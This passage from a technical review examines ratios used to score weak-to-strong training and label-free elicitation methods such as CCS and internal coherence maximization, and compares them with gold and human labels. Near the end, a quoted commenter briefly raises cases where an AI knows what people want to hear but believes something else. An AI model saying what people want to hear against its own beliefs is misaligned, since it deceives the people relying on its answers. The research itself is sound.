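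A negative share means that the floor would have been the better choice. For RoBERTa, CCS scored 62.1% against a calibrated floor of 64.3% and a ceiling of 79.8%, so its share is −0.14. But the size of a negative share is hard to interpret. T0's share of −4.0 reflects the narrow gap as well as the poor result, and a method that fell equally far below the floor on a model with a 20-point gap would get about −0.5.

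One such value can dominate an average. With the uncalibrated floor, the mean share is 0.39 for the five models other than T0. Adding T0 lowers the mean to −0.33 but the median only from 0.41 to 0.37. Medians are safer here, and Burns and colleagues reported them for their language tasks in 2023. Dropping datasets without a usable gap, as EleutherAI did, also helps, provided the rule for dropping them doesn't depend on how well the method did.

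Even without an extreme case, the result depends on whether researchers average before or after dividing. Measured from the calibrated floor, CCS recovers 0.24 of the gap when the share is calculated from mean accuracies, but 0.20 when a share is calculated for each of the five models and then averaged. Both figures are valid, but the first gives more weight to models with a wide gap, such as T5, while the second counts every model equally.

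### Noise in all three scores

The floor and the ceiling are measurements too, and errors in them affect the ratio. Shi and colleagues checked this on MATH, a set of competition-style maths problems, with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model supervising one with 67 billion. They had scored their models on 500 test problems and repeated the evaluation on 5,000. One of their students, which they had trained only on questions that the supervisor answered fairly consistently, had these accuracies:

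| Test problems | Weak supervisor (%) | Student (%) | Ceiling (%) | PGR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 11.4 | 19.6 | 19.6 | 100 |
| 5,000 | 9.34 | 17.58 | 20.12 | 76 |

The student appeared to recover the whole gap on the smaller set, but it left almost a quarter of the gap unrecovered on the larger one.

The difference is not surprising for a sample of this size. With 500 problems, a student at 19.6% accuracy has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Because the gap is only 8.2 points, an error of that size changes PGR by about 22 points, before counting any error in the floor or ceiling. A single extra correct answer adds 2.4 points to PGR. With 5,000 problems, the student's standard error would change PGR by about 7 points.

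On the larger set, this student's PGR fell below 100% because the student scored 2 points lower while the ceiling was half a point higher. Shi and colleagues attribute the slightly lower PGRs on that set to the weak model's lower accuracy, but that alone would have left this student's PGR at 100%.

They conclude that the smaller set is reliable enough, and the accuracies on the two sets are similar. A claim of full recovery is less reliable. Of the 13 students they compared on both sets, eight had a PGR of at least 100% on the 500 problems, but only three did on the 5,000.

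Their most striking result also comes from a small gap. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a Llama 3 supervisor scored 74.8% and the ceiling was 80.36%. Plain training on weak labels gave 75.2%, a PGR of 7%. Their full method gave 81.5%, a PGR of 120.5%. The gap between the two methods was therefore 6.3 points in accuracy but 113 points in PGR. The full method's score was also the best of 24 variants, and picking the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate the improvement.

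A PGR above 100% means the student beat the model trained on gold labels. If the result isn't just noise, training on gold labels did not bring out everything that model could do, so its score was not a true ceiling.

### Using the strong model itself as the floor

A positive PGR doesn't show that weak labels were useful, because a student can beat a poor supervisor and still perform worse than it did before fine-tuning. In the 2023 chess experiments, some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same large model with no fine-tuning. That model's pretraining data had included chess games, so it could already solve many puzzles.

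Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, avoid this by using the strong model's own zero-shot accuracy as the floor. They studied easy-to-hard generalization, in which a model learns from easy questions with reliable labels and then answers hard ones. Their ratio is the supervision gap recovered:

SGR = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

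All three terms are scores on hard test questions. "Easy" and "hard" refer to the labelled questions the model learned from, and "unsupervised" means it had none. In *CHAI Presentation*, a set of slides about this work, Hase gives example scores of 83.1% without labelled examples, 89.7% with easy ones and 89.9% with hard ones. The SGR is 6.6 / 6.8, or 97%.

Across four datasets of science, maths and general-knowledge questions, Hase and colleagues usually got an SGR between 70% and 100%. It fell when the example questions were much easier than the test questions. On a test of college-level science and maths, prompting a Llama 2 model with eighth-grade questions gave an SGR of 74%, and third-grade questions gave 57%.

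They chose this floor because an unsupervised strong model can do much better than a trained weak one, as it did in their experiments. With a zero-shot floor, though, any improvement from labelled examples might come only from learning the answer format. To check, they also tried trivially simple examples in the right format. Accuracy still varied with the difficulty of the examples, so format probably didn't explain all of the improvement.

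These results are encouraging for elicitation, but an SGR of 97% doesn't mean the same thing as a PGR of 97%, because the easy questions had correct labels and the model never had to overcome a supervisor's mistakes. The SGR can also be unstable for the same reason as PGR. In the example from the slides, a one-point change in the score with easy questions would change the SGR by 15 points.

### Comparing with direct training on the few gold labels

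The weak supervisor in the 2023 experiments learned from gold labels. Someone who has those labels could skip the supervisor and train the large model on them directly, and PGR doesn't reveal which would work better. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, propose the outperforming ratio (OPR) for this comparison:

OPR = error of the strong model trained directly on the few gold labels / error of the strong model trained on weak labels

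Error here means excess risk, the average squared distance between a model's predictions and the true values. If the ratio is below 1, direct training is more accurate, and it doesn't require training a supervisor.

Their theory shows how PGR and OPR can disagree. They treat fine-tuning as linear regression, in which the weak model uses d_w features of the data, the strong model uses d_s, and the overlap between the two sets is d_o. There are n gold labels with noise of variance σ², and N weak labels. When both models can represent the task almost perfectly, nearly all the error comes from that noise:

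weak supervisor: σ² · d_w / (n − d_w − 1)

student: σ² · [d_o + (d_s / N)(d_w − d_o)] / (n − d_w − 1)

direct training: σ² · d_s / (n − d_s − 1)

The student inherits the supervisor's errors in the features they share. Errors in the other features act as random noise in the student's training and average out as N grows.

In their simulations, Dong and colleagues set d_w to 200 and d_s to 100. Suppose there are 400 gold labels and enough weak labels that the terms divided by N and the ceiling model's error are negligible. With an overlap of 10, the formulas give a PGR of 0.95 and an OPR of 6.7, so weak supervision is clearly worthwhile. With an overlap of 90, PGR is 0.55, which would be respectable compared with the 2023 results, but OPR is 0.74, so training the student directly on the gold labels would have been better.

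The simulations showed the same pattern. When overlap was high, students beat their supervisors but not the model trained directly on gold labels. When overlap was low, they could beat both, until there were enough gold labels for direct training to win. Real fine-tuning is messier than linear regression, so these results show what can happen but don't predict how any particular language model will perform.

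### Which question each ratio answers

The ratios differ mainly in what they take as the alternative to the method:

| Ratio | Alternative to the method | Question |
|---|---|---|
| PGR | The weak supervisor's own answers | How much of the strong model's advantage over its supervisor survives training on the supervisor's labels? |
| SGR | The strong model with no labelled examples | How much of the benefit of hard labelled questions do easy ones provide? |
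| Share above calibrated zero-shot | A well-adjusted prompt | How much of the benefit of labels does a method achieve without them? |
| Share above chance | Guessing | How much of the labelled model's advantage over guessing does the method achieve? |
| OPR | The strong model trained on the few gold labels | Are those labels better spent on a supervisor or on the strong model? |

The calibrated zero-shot comparison is the most direct one for an unsupervised method, because neither side uses labelled examples. Researchers can also calculate a PGR using an outside weak supervisor, but the result then depends on which one they pick. CCS's average of 71.2% would give a PGR of 0.47 against a supervisor with 60% accuracy, but −0.44 against one with 75%.

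## Matching gold labels with internal coherence maximization

CCS scored 12.5 points below a probe trained on gold labels. Internal coherence maximization (ICM), which Wen and colleagues proposed in 2025, scored about one point below training on gold labels on two benchmarks. ICM produces labels for fine-tuning and doesn't use the network's activations.

### Scoring a whole set of labels

ICM scores a set of labels together. A set gets a high score if the model could guess any one of its labels after seeing all the others. To measure this for one item, researchers put every other item and its label into the prompt, then record the probability of the item's own label as the next word. They repeat this for every item and add up the logarithms:

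P(D) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled items)

Here D is the labelled set, xᵢ is an item and yᵢ is its label. Wen and colleagues call this sum mutual predictability. Its highest value is zero, which it approaches when the labels follow a single rule the model can pick up, such as "true claims get True".

"Everything gets True" is also a rule, and a model that has just seen a long list of Trues will confidently predict another. ICM therefore also counts contradictions:

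I(D) = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(i, j)

where c(i, j) is 1 if the labels on items i and j contradict each other and 0 otherwise. The rules for spotting a contradiction are simple. Two solutions to the same maths problem can't both be True if their final answers differ, and neither can "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". The combined score is

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

Wen and colleagues started with α at 50. They sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search was slow, without checking the effect on accuracy.

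Four claims about honesty and lying show how the score works. The probabilities are invented.

1. Honesty is better than lying.
2. Lying is better than honesty.
3. Honest people are easier to trust than liars.
4. Liars are easier to trust than honest people.

Claims 1 and 2 can't both be True, and neither can claims 3 and 4. The double sum counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

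| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, False, True, False | 0.9 for all four | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.9 for all four | −0.42 | 4 | −25.1 |
| False, True, False, True | 0.8 for all four | −0.89 | 0 | −44.6 |
| True, False, True, True | 0.7, 0.5, 0.7, 0.2 | −3.02 | 2 | −152.8 |

The sensible labels and the all-True labels are equally predictable here, so their scores differ only by the penalty for contradictions. That penalty is small enough that the all-True labels would score best in the table if their probabilities were 0.92 instead of 0.9. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing U alone left many contradictions, so they added a step that repairs them.

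The third set reverses every label in the sensible set. It contains no contradictions, and CCS can't distinguish a reversed set from a correct one without extra information. ICM has an advantage because its labels are words. The base model's training text uses "True" and "False" many times in their ordinary senses, so reversed labels should be harder for it to predict, which is why they have a lower probability in the table. Researchers therefore don't need test labels to decide which of the two groups means "true". In one test, Wen and colleagues started the search from labels that were all wrong, and accuracy fell only moderately.

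### Building the set one label at a time

With 2,560 items and two possible labels each, the number of possible label sets has 771 digits, so nobody can score them all. ICM uses an approximate search based on simulated annealing, a technique that sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck. The search works as follows:

1. Pick about eight items, label them at random and repair any contradictions.
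2. Pick another item. It can be one that already has a label, so the search can correct earlier mistakes. Unlabelled items that could contradict a labelled one get extra weight, for example 100 times the usual.
3. Put the labelled items in the prompt, and propose whichever label the model finds more probable for the new item.
4. If the proposal contradicts an existing label, try every consistent combination of labels for the two items. Keep the combination with the highest U if it improves the score.
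5. Calculate Δ, the change in U. If U has gone up, accept the new set. If not, accept it with probability exp(Δ/T).

T is the temperature, which falls as the search goes on. At iteration n,

T = max(0.01, 10 / (1 + 0.99 · log n))

With natural logarithms, T is 10 at the first iteration and about 1.3 at the thousandth, so the chance of accepting a change that lowers U by 5 falls from 61% to 2%.

The number of starting labels is a compromise. With none, the model has no context and its labels are close to random. Wen and colleagues also tried starting with labels on every item, either random or taken from the model's zero-shot answers, but the search often got stuck. This may be because a search that repairs one pair at a time has trouble leaving a bad pattern once many labels support it. In the table, for example, changing claim 2 from True to False in the all-True set produces the last row,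 which scores far worse than either consistent set.

For a small version of the search, suppose it starts with two random labels, True for claim 2 and True for claim 3. They fit together badly, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, so U is −106.0. The search then picks claim 1, and the model finds True more probable. That contradicts the label on claim 2, so the repair step compares three options:

| Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 | Probabilities of the three labels | U(D) |
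|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | True | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | −33.5 |
| False | False | True | 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 | −131.6 |
| False | True | True | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | −166.2 |

The search accepts the first option because it raises U by 72.5, and this removes the wrong starting label on claim 2. Claim 4 is then labeled False, which contradicts nothing and raises U by another 12.4, resulting in the sensible set of labels.

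The order of these steps matters. If the search had scored the new label before repairing the contradiction, it could have rejected a correct label because it conflicted with wrong ones already in the set.

The formula also makes it hard to add any label. A log probability is never positive, so a new item's own term cannot raise U. With α at 50, even a label with a probability of 0.9 lowers U by 5.3. U rises only if the new label makes the others easier to predict by more than that, or if the repair removes contradictions. This fits Wen and colleagues' observation that a large α usually gave better labels but led to many rejections.

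### Cost and a version for longer texts

In runs on 128 items, the search took 2.0 to 3.9 iterations per item on average, depending on the dataset. But each iteration recalculates mutual predictability by running the network once for every item labelled so far. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that the number of runs therefore grows with the square of the number of items. Labelling 256 items takes at least 33,000 runs, which took them hours with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on four H200 chips.

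The labelled items must also fit into one prompt, which rules out long texts. For data such as training conversations for assistants, where one example can take up thousands of tokens, Wen and colleagues replaced the prompt with fine-tuning. They first label the whole dataset with the model's own predictions and split it into several parts, keeping items that could contradict each other in the same part. They then relabel each part using a model fine-tuned on all the other parts. To remove contradictions, they keep the most confident label in each group of related items and make the rest consistent with it. Then they merge the parts and repeat the process.

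This method needs one training run per part in each round instead of one per item, and it can label many items at once. But it starts from the model's predictions for every item, and the original search often got stuck from this kind of start.

### The gold-label comparison

The two main tests of ICM against gold labels used GSM8K and TruthfulQA. In both, the model judged whether a proposed answer was correct. Wen and colleagues set the GSM8K gold labels by checking the final answer and having Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the reasoning steps with the benchmark's solution.

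They fine-tuned one copy of the base model on ICM's labels and another on gold labels, then tested both on held-out items. The ICM results are averages of three runs:

| | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
| Training items | 2,560 | 2,560 |
| Test items | 2,971 | 1,000 |
| Zero-shot accuracy (%) | 48 | 60 |
| Accuracy with ICM labels (%) | 77.0 ± 0.8 | 90.9 ± 0.6 |
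| Accuracy with gold labels (%) | 78.1 | 92.0 |
| Share of the gap recovered, from zero-shot | 0.96 | 0.97 |

They also used the 70B model on Alpaca, with 2,048 training items, where the more interesting comparison is with human labels.

These shares don't depend much on the choice of floor, unlike those for CCS. ICM is only 1.1 points below the ceiling on each benchmark, so it would still recover most of the gap even if the floor came from a much better zero-shot prompt. If zero-shot accuracy on GSM8K were 63% instead of 48%, the share would still be 0.93.

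The difference of 1.1 points, or 11 questions on TruthfulQA and about 33 solutions on GSM8K, is also small compared with the uncertainty in the test. If the errors of the two fine-tuned models were independent, chance alone could shift the difference by about 2 points on GSM8K and 2.5 on TruthfulQA. The results are therefore compatible with no difference, but also with gold labels being 3 points better. "Matches" is a fair description of these results, but they don't prove that the two are equal.

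### Smaller and larger models

Wen and colleagues also ran TruthfulQA with the 8B model, and ICM fell moderately short of gold labels. With the 70B model, ICM did about as well as gold labels. They suggest that elicitation improves as the base model becomes more capable.

That is plausible, but comparing two models on one dataset can't distinguish it from other explanations. A smaller model might have learned fewer of the answers, or it might have learned them but be worse at inferring a rule from examples in a prompt, which would make mutual predictability a poorer guide. The 8B model matched gold labels on GSM8K, so size alone doesn't determine the result. In their later work on training assistants, the stronger of two Claude models did worse with ICM than with 5,000 human labels.

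### Checking for leaked labels

Wen and colleagues reran ICM on a file without labels and also ran it several times on different datasets. Their separate replication used Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the results are unlikely to come from a bug in one program or an oddity of Llama.

These checks could still have missed label information that entered by another route. In their shorter account, Wen and colleagues describe the consistency rule for TruthfulQA as forbidding two different answers to the same question from both being marked correct. Shrivastava and colleagues report that the experiments actually grouped the answers by their gold labels. Two answers had to get the same predicted label if their gold labels matched, and different predicted labels if they didn't.

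This rule reveals a lot about the gold labels. Six answers to one question can be labelled in 64 ways, but if the gold labels divide them into two groups, the rule leaves only two. One of Shrivastava and colleagues' examples is a question about the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government. The proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, all with the gold label False. If a model labels London correctly, the rule supplies the correct label for Saint Petersburg. Deleting the gold labels from the file wouldn't remove this information if the file still recorded which answers belonged together.

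So the 90.9% on TruthfulQA isn't entirely label-free. The leak probably doesn't explain most of that score, because removing the consistency rule made the TruthfulQA results only moderately worse. The GSM8K result is closer to label-free, because its rule compares the final answers of different solutions and doesn't require gold labels.

The benchmarks might also have been in Llama's pretraining text. Wen and colleagues couldn't inspect that text, but they give several reasons to think this wasn't a serious problem. They had changed the format of both benchmarks, and related work had found signs of leakage in Qwen models but not in Llama models. They also argue that a model that had memorized the answers would have scored higher than 48% and 60% zero-shot. That last argument is weak, because ICM is meant for models that contain knowledge their zero-shot answers don't show, and memorized answers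 could be part of that knowledge.

### What "matches gold" means

The claim is that ICM labels and gold labels lead to similar test accuracy when the base model, number of training items and training method are the same.

The two models can have similar accuracy and still make different mistakes. On TruthfulQA, one was wrong on 9.1% of the test items and the other on 8.0%. They could disagree on as few as 1.1% of the items, if they shared nearly all their errors, or on as many as 17.1%, if they shared none. Similar accuracy also doesn't show that ICM labelled the training items correctly, since a model can learn a task well from labels that contain errors.

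The number of training items matters too. When Shrivastava and colleagues used more than ten times as many training items on GSM8K and Alpaca, accuracy with gold labels rose by about 10 points. With the simpler label-free methods they tested, accuracy rose less or not at all, and in some runs it fell to 50–55%. They didn't test ICM at that size, so it might do better than those methods. But if a larger set of gold labels raised the GSM8K ceiling from 78.1% to 88.1% and ICM stayed at 77.0%, the share of the gap it closes would fall from 0.96 to 0.72.

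In practice, this result means that ICM could replace about 2,500 gold labels on these two tasks, which is a useful amount of labelling to save. It does not show that ICM brings out everything the model knows, which would be a much broader claim.

### Coherence as regularization

Wen and colleagues designed ICM on intuition and tested it by experiment. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a mathematical account of why methods of this kind might work. They take a complete set of answers, one per question, and define its coherence as the log probability of the whole set under the pretrained model:

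χ = log₂ p(y₁) + log₂ p(y₂ | y₁) + log₂ p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) + …

Every term also depends on the question being answered. The negative of χ is roughly the number of bits needed to encode the answers, using a code that is shorter for answers to which the model assigns higher probability. Answers that follow a pattern need fewer bits because each one makes the next more predictable.

Coherence measures how well each answer can be predicted from the ones before it, while ICM's mutual predictability uses all the others. The paper's example about sauces shows the difference. Suppose someone puts mayonnaise on both burgers and fries with probability 0.3. The other four pairs combine mustard or something else on burgers with ketchup or something else on fries, and each has a probability of 0.175. Mustard is more common on burgers than mayonnaise, at 0.35 against 0.3, but mayonnaise on both is the most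 likely pair and therefore the most coherent.

Mutual predictability also favours mayonnaise here, but it would do so even if the habit were rare. The lower half of this table reduces its probability to 0.04 and raises the other four pairs to 0.24 each:

| Probability of mayonnaise on both | Pair of answers | Coherence (bits) | Mutual predictability (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Mayonnaise, mayonnaise | −1.74 | 0 |
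| 0.30 | Mustard, ketchup | −2.51 | −2 |
| 0.04 | Mayonnaise, mayonnaise | −4.64 | 0 |
| 0.04 | Mustard, ketchup | −2.06 | −2 |

Mayonnaise on one food always means mayonnaise on the other, so each answer predicts the other perfectly, however unusual the pair is. Mutual predictability ignores how unlikely the pattern was to begin with, which coherence takes into account. The all-True labels score well for the same reason. Qiu and colleagues argue that the two measures roughly agree when there are many items and each extra example hardly changes the model's predictions.

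Their main argument is that coherence works as a form of regularization. A flexible model can fit its labelled examples perfectly and still fail on new ones, so researchers often subtract a penalty for complexity when choosing between solutions. Qiu and colleagues use the length of the description as that penalty. For N labelled examples, the best set of answers is the one that maximizes

accuracy on the N examples − √[(2 · bits + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

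With probability at least 1 − δ, accuracy on the labelled examples differs from accuracy on all the questions by no more than the square root. If the answers take 100 bits to describe, there are 10,000 labelled examples, and δ is 1%, this limit is about 10 percentage points.

The length of the description depends on the prior, the distribution the code is based on. Qiu and colleagues prove that a lower bound on accuracy is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the process that produced the correct answers. They argue that a pretrained language model is the best available approximation of that process because it has learned from the largest sample.

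On this account, the supervision in ICM comes from pretraining. If the correct labels for a task are already the most compressible ones under the pretrained model, a few thousand gold labels mostly identify a solution that a search for coherence would find anyway, so the two methods should reach similar accuracy. This fits the earlier finding that eliciting a capability can take only a few bits from labelled examples.

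The account also suggests that gold labels should outperform ICM when the right answers depend on something the model has no reason to expect, such as a private taste for poems about the sun. Those answers won't be especially coherent, and ICM did no better than chance when tested on that preference.

### How far the theory reaches

The proof concerns a method that maximizes both coherence and accuracy on labelled examples, so it doesn't directly cover ICM, which has no labelled examples. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that maximizing coherence alone can be equivalent to maximizing both, because the pretrained model already reflects the examples it learned from. They support the conjecture with a heuristic argument, and it requires the number of unlabelled questions to be in proportion to the amount of relevant labelled data.

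The proof also requires log₂(1/δ) to be much larger than the number of bits in the description. For a set of answers that takes 500 bits, δ would have to be far below 1 in 2⁵⁰⁰, so the guarantee is about extraordinarily unlucky outcomes. Qiu and colleagues call this assumption strong and warn that a method with the best lower bound can still do worse than others in typical cases. They haven't compared coherence with other forms of regularization.

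Two more assumptions concern the model. The first is that the order of the examples doesn't affect the total probability, which is only approximately true of prompts and fine-tuning. The second is that the correct answers are more coherent than the average response under the pretrained model, although they needn't be the most likely answer to every question. If the second assumption fails, Qiu and colleagues expect the search may settle on coherent but false answers.

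Which of those happens could depend on the size of the dataset. Suppose that answering according to a popular misconception takes 10 more bits to establish than answering truthfully, but each label then takes 0.01 fewer bits to predict. The truthful answers would be more coherent by 9 bits over 100 labels, but the misconception's answers would be more coherent by almost 16 bits over 2,560 labels. Qiu and colleagues similarly warn that too many unlabelled questions from one narrow area can overwhelm what the model learned in pretraining.

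Their experiments give the idea some support. They had a small Llama model repeatedly regenerate its answers to 100 GSM8K problems, using its other current answers as examples. After 40 rounds, accuracy on 200 held-out problems had risen from about 30% to between 38% and 40%. This shows that making answers fit together can improve them, but it doesn't test the explanation for matching gold labels, because there was no gold-label comparison and the model had already been instruction-tuned.

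It is also uncertain whether mutual predictability is the main cause of ICM's accuracy. In the comments on a forum post by Wen and colleagues, a researcher supervising follow-up experiments said they had become more sceptical that it is. If the accuracy came mostly from something else, the theory could be correct about coherence and still not explain ICM's results.

Qiu and colleagues also ran an experiment in which answers became more coherent by taking on the same tone, which has little to do with truth. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost their job, and regenerated the answers for 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until an explanation of photosynthesis included the phrase "biochemical becoming". The researchers describe the setup as lightly cherry-picked,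 and they measured how similar the answers were, not whether they were correct.

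## Using human labels as the baseline to beat

ICM came within about one point of gold labels on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. But there are no gold labels for a task that people can't judge reliably. The alternative to ICM is paying people to label the task anyway, so the main question is whether ICM's labels train a better model than human labels do.

Matching gold labels and beating human labels are separate claims. Careful people given worked solutions would label school maths problems almost perfectly, so a method could match gold labels there without improving on human labels. On tasks where people do little better than guessing, a method could easily beat their labels and still elicit only part of what the model can do.

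To show that a method beats human labels, researchers need a test that is more reliable than those labels. Wen and colleagues used a vote among several people for Alpaca and each blogger's recorded gender for a set of blog posts. For assistants based on Claude, Anthropic's family of models, they used a benchmark and a separate model as the judge.

### Dropping the weak labels

Wen and colleagues describe unsupervised elicitation as a special case of weak-to-strong training. The confidence loss from OpenAI's 2023 study shows the connection. Weak labels make up a quarter of the target when α, the weight on the student's own answers, is 0.75. If α were 1, the student would learn only from itself. ICM also uses no weak labels, but it searches for answers that fit together instead of accepting the model's first predictions.

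Dropping weak labels removes both their mistakes and the information they contain about the task. Whether this helps depends on the kind of mistakes. A vote among several annotators will cancel out many random slips, but adding more votes won't correct a misconception that most people share.

The argument for doing without human labels is therefore strongest where people make the same errors. One researcher, commenting on Wen and colleagues' forum post, said that cases in which an AI knows what people want to hear but believes something else are among the most important. None of the comparisons with human labels was designed to test such cases.

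### One annotator's preferences on Alpaca

Each Alpaca item has an instruction and two responses, and the model predicts which response people prefer. The human training labels came from one person per pair, and the labels for the 933 test pairs came from a majority vote of four people. Accuracy was 68.0% with ICM labels, 65.5% with human labels and 65.2% with GPT-4o labels.

ICM beats human labels by 2.5 points, or about 23 test pairs. If the two models' errors were independent, chance could shift the difference by about 4 points. The models probably fail on many of the same pairs, which would make the comparison more precise, but the lead is still small.

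Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) probably describe the same human labels in *AlpacaFarm*. They gave 34 crowdworkers a test of 25 questions and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers more than 70% of the time. Median pay was $21 an hour, and labelling 10,000 pairs cost $3,000. One annotator agreed with the majority of three others on only 66% of pairs.

A simple model gives a rough idea of how many labels were wrong. Suppose each annotator independently picks the generally preferred response with probability p, which is the same for every pair. The majority of three is then right with probability

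q = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

and a fourth annotator agrees with that majority with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Setting this to 0.66 gives a p of about 0.74 and a q of about 0.83. About 26% of single-annotator labels would be wrong, compared with 17% of majority labels. Real pairs vary in difficulty, so these figures are only approximate. But at the prices in *AlpacaFarm*, two more votes on every training pair would have cost about $1,200 and made the human baseline noticeably stronger.

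A model can also beat a single annotator without exceeding people's collective knowledge. Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4, using one prompt, agreed with the human majority 68% of the time, slightly more often than a single person did. GPT-4 was also more consistent, with its repeated judgements differing from their own majority 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people. ICM may have a similar advantage, since one model labels every pair.

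Other features of the test favoured the human labels. The annotators tended to prefer longer responses, so a model trained on their labels could learn this preference and score better on test labels from similar annotators. ICM still scored higher, although it had no human labels from which to learn this preference.

The number of labels could matter more than any of this. Shrivastava and colleagues gained 10 points from the full set of gold labels, and a quarter of that gain would erase ICM's lead, unless ICM also improved with more data. How researchers use the labels also matters, because fine-tuning can use all of them, while a prompt has room for only a limited number.

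### Guessing an author's gender

In another experiment, a model or a person reads two blog posts and chooses the one more likely to be by a man. Wen and colleagues hired five freelance annotators through Upwork, all native speakers with extensive reading and writing experience. They were about 60% accurate on the test items and 53.8% accurate on the training items. A Llama model reached 79.7% with ICM labels and 80.5% with gold labels.

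This is the stronger evidence that ICM can beat human labels, because the lead is large and the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the text. The human labels are only 53.8% accurate, so a model can learn very little from them.

Pooling the votes probably wouldn't have made this a strong baseline. If the reported accuracies are for individual annotators and their errors are independent, a majority of five would be right about 68% of the time on the test items and 57% on the training items. If the figures already describe a majority vote, pooling the same votes would add nothing.

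People have done much better on related tasks, however. Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2014), in *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*, ran an online game in which players guessed the gender of Dutch Twitter users from 20 to 40 tweets. Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text*, paid crowdworkers to do this from 20 English tweets. Their accuracies were as follows, in per cent:

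| Study | Individual guesses | Majority vote | Automatic classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 71 | 84 (about 210 guesses per user) | 69 |
| Flekova and colleagues | 75.7 | 85.8 (nine guesses per user) | 82.9 |

In the study by Flekova and colleagues, the classifier scored 7 points higher than individual guesses but 3 points lower than the majority vote. Whether the classifier appears to outperform people therefore depends on whether their votes are pooled. Most of the gain from pooling came from the first three votes, and votes after the fifth added very little.

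Several tweets from one person may give better clues than a pair of blog posts, so the annotators hired by Wen and colleagues may have had a harder task. Still, these results make it risky to treat 60% as the limit of human ability. Other annotators, or the same ones after practice with the correct answers, might have done better.

A model trained on people's labels can be more accurate than the people themselves. Student models in the weak-to-strong experiments usually beat their supervisors, so the humans' 60% is not a sufficient baseline for ICM's 79.7%. Wen and colleagues report that ICM also did significantly better than training on the human labels.

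Flekova and colleagues trained one classifier on annotators' majority guesses of users' gender and another on the users' real gender. The first scored 83.4% and the second 85.3%, so good human labels were almost as useful as gold ones. But the annotators mistook men for women more often than the reverse, and majority voting did not remove this shared bias. The classifier trained on their guesses made that error even more often, recognising 79% of the men, compared with 86% for the classifier trained on the real labels.

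On the blog posts, labels from GPT-4o led to 77.0% accuracy. If the annotators' 60% is the floor, ICM recovers 0.96 of the gap to gold labels. With GPT-4o's labels as the floor, it recovers 0.77, and its lead over the floor shrinks from almost 20 points to 2.7. Many people could use GPT-4o instead of hiring annotators, although it is not a label-free alternative, since its developers trained it with human feedback.

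### Claude reward models and assistants

Wen and colleagues also tried ICM on data that Anthropic had used to train Claude. They began with a reward model, which scores how good a response is, and then used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. They evaluated the reward models on RewardBench, where a model passes an item if it scores the preferred response above the rejected one (*Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025).

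In the first version of the experiment, ICM labelled about 6,000 of nearly 400,000 examples. A reward model trained on those labels then labelled the rest, and the researchers trained a final reward model on the result. The final model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, compared with 72.2% for one trained on human labels. An assistant trained with the unsupervised reward model won 60% of comparisons against one trained with the human-supervised reward model.

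The human-supervised assistant was well below Anthropic's best at the time. The released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer on far more data and with a stronger reward model, won 92% of its comparisons with that assistant. The 60% result therefore shows that ICM did better in a matched experiment, but it doesn't show that ICM could replace the full process behind a commercial assistant.

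Later experiments varied the model and the number of preference pairs. Wen and colleagues gave ICM 5,000 unlabelled pairs and compared the result with training on 512 human labels. ICM's lead was 15.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 6% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Average scores on RewardBench were:

| Model | ICM, 512 pairs | ICM, 5,000 pairs | 512 human labels | 5,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.54–0.60 | Slightly below ICM |
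| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.73–0.75 | Above ICM |

The results for 512 human labels are ranges because they are calculated from the reported leads, which could be percentage points or relative gains. With Sonnet, ICM did about as well with 512 pairs as with 512 human labels, so its 6% lead came mostly from having almost ten times as many pairs. With Haiku, ICM was ahead even when both had 512.

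Comparing 5,000 unlabelled pairs with 512 labelled ones is reasonable if labels are scarce. But at the price in *AlpacaFarm*, 5,000 human labels would cost only about $1,500. The comparison is more relevant to tasks that need scarce experts, the kind Wen and colleagues had in mind.

Sonnet's result with 5,000 human labels goes against the simple expectation that ICM should do better relative to human labels as models improve. The reward model trained on those labels scored 0.66 on two difficult parts of the benchmark, one on chat and one on maths, where most of the others were close to chance. The human labels may have taught Sonnet something that ICM couldn't bring out. Wen and colleagues still expect unsupervised methods to beat human labels once models are broadly superhuman at the tasks, but these experiments don't test that.

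An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet had similarly mixed results. When trained with the unsupervised reward model, it matched the human-supervised version on average, but scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding. Human labels are therefore the better choice for a coding assistant.

### Judges and test sets

The judge in the Haiku comparison was the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If it was trained on human preferences similar to those behind the human-supervised assistant, it might favour that assistant. If Claude models share preferences of their own, it might favour the assistant trained on labels from another Claude model. Without ratings from people or some other independent judge, the direction of any bias is unknown.

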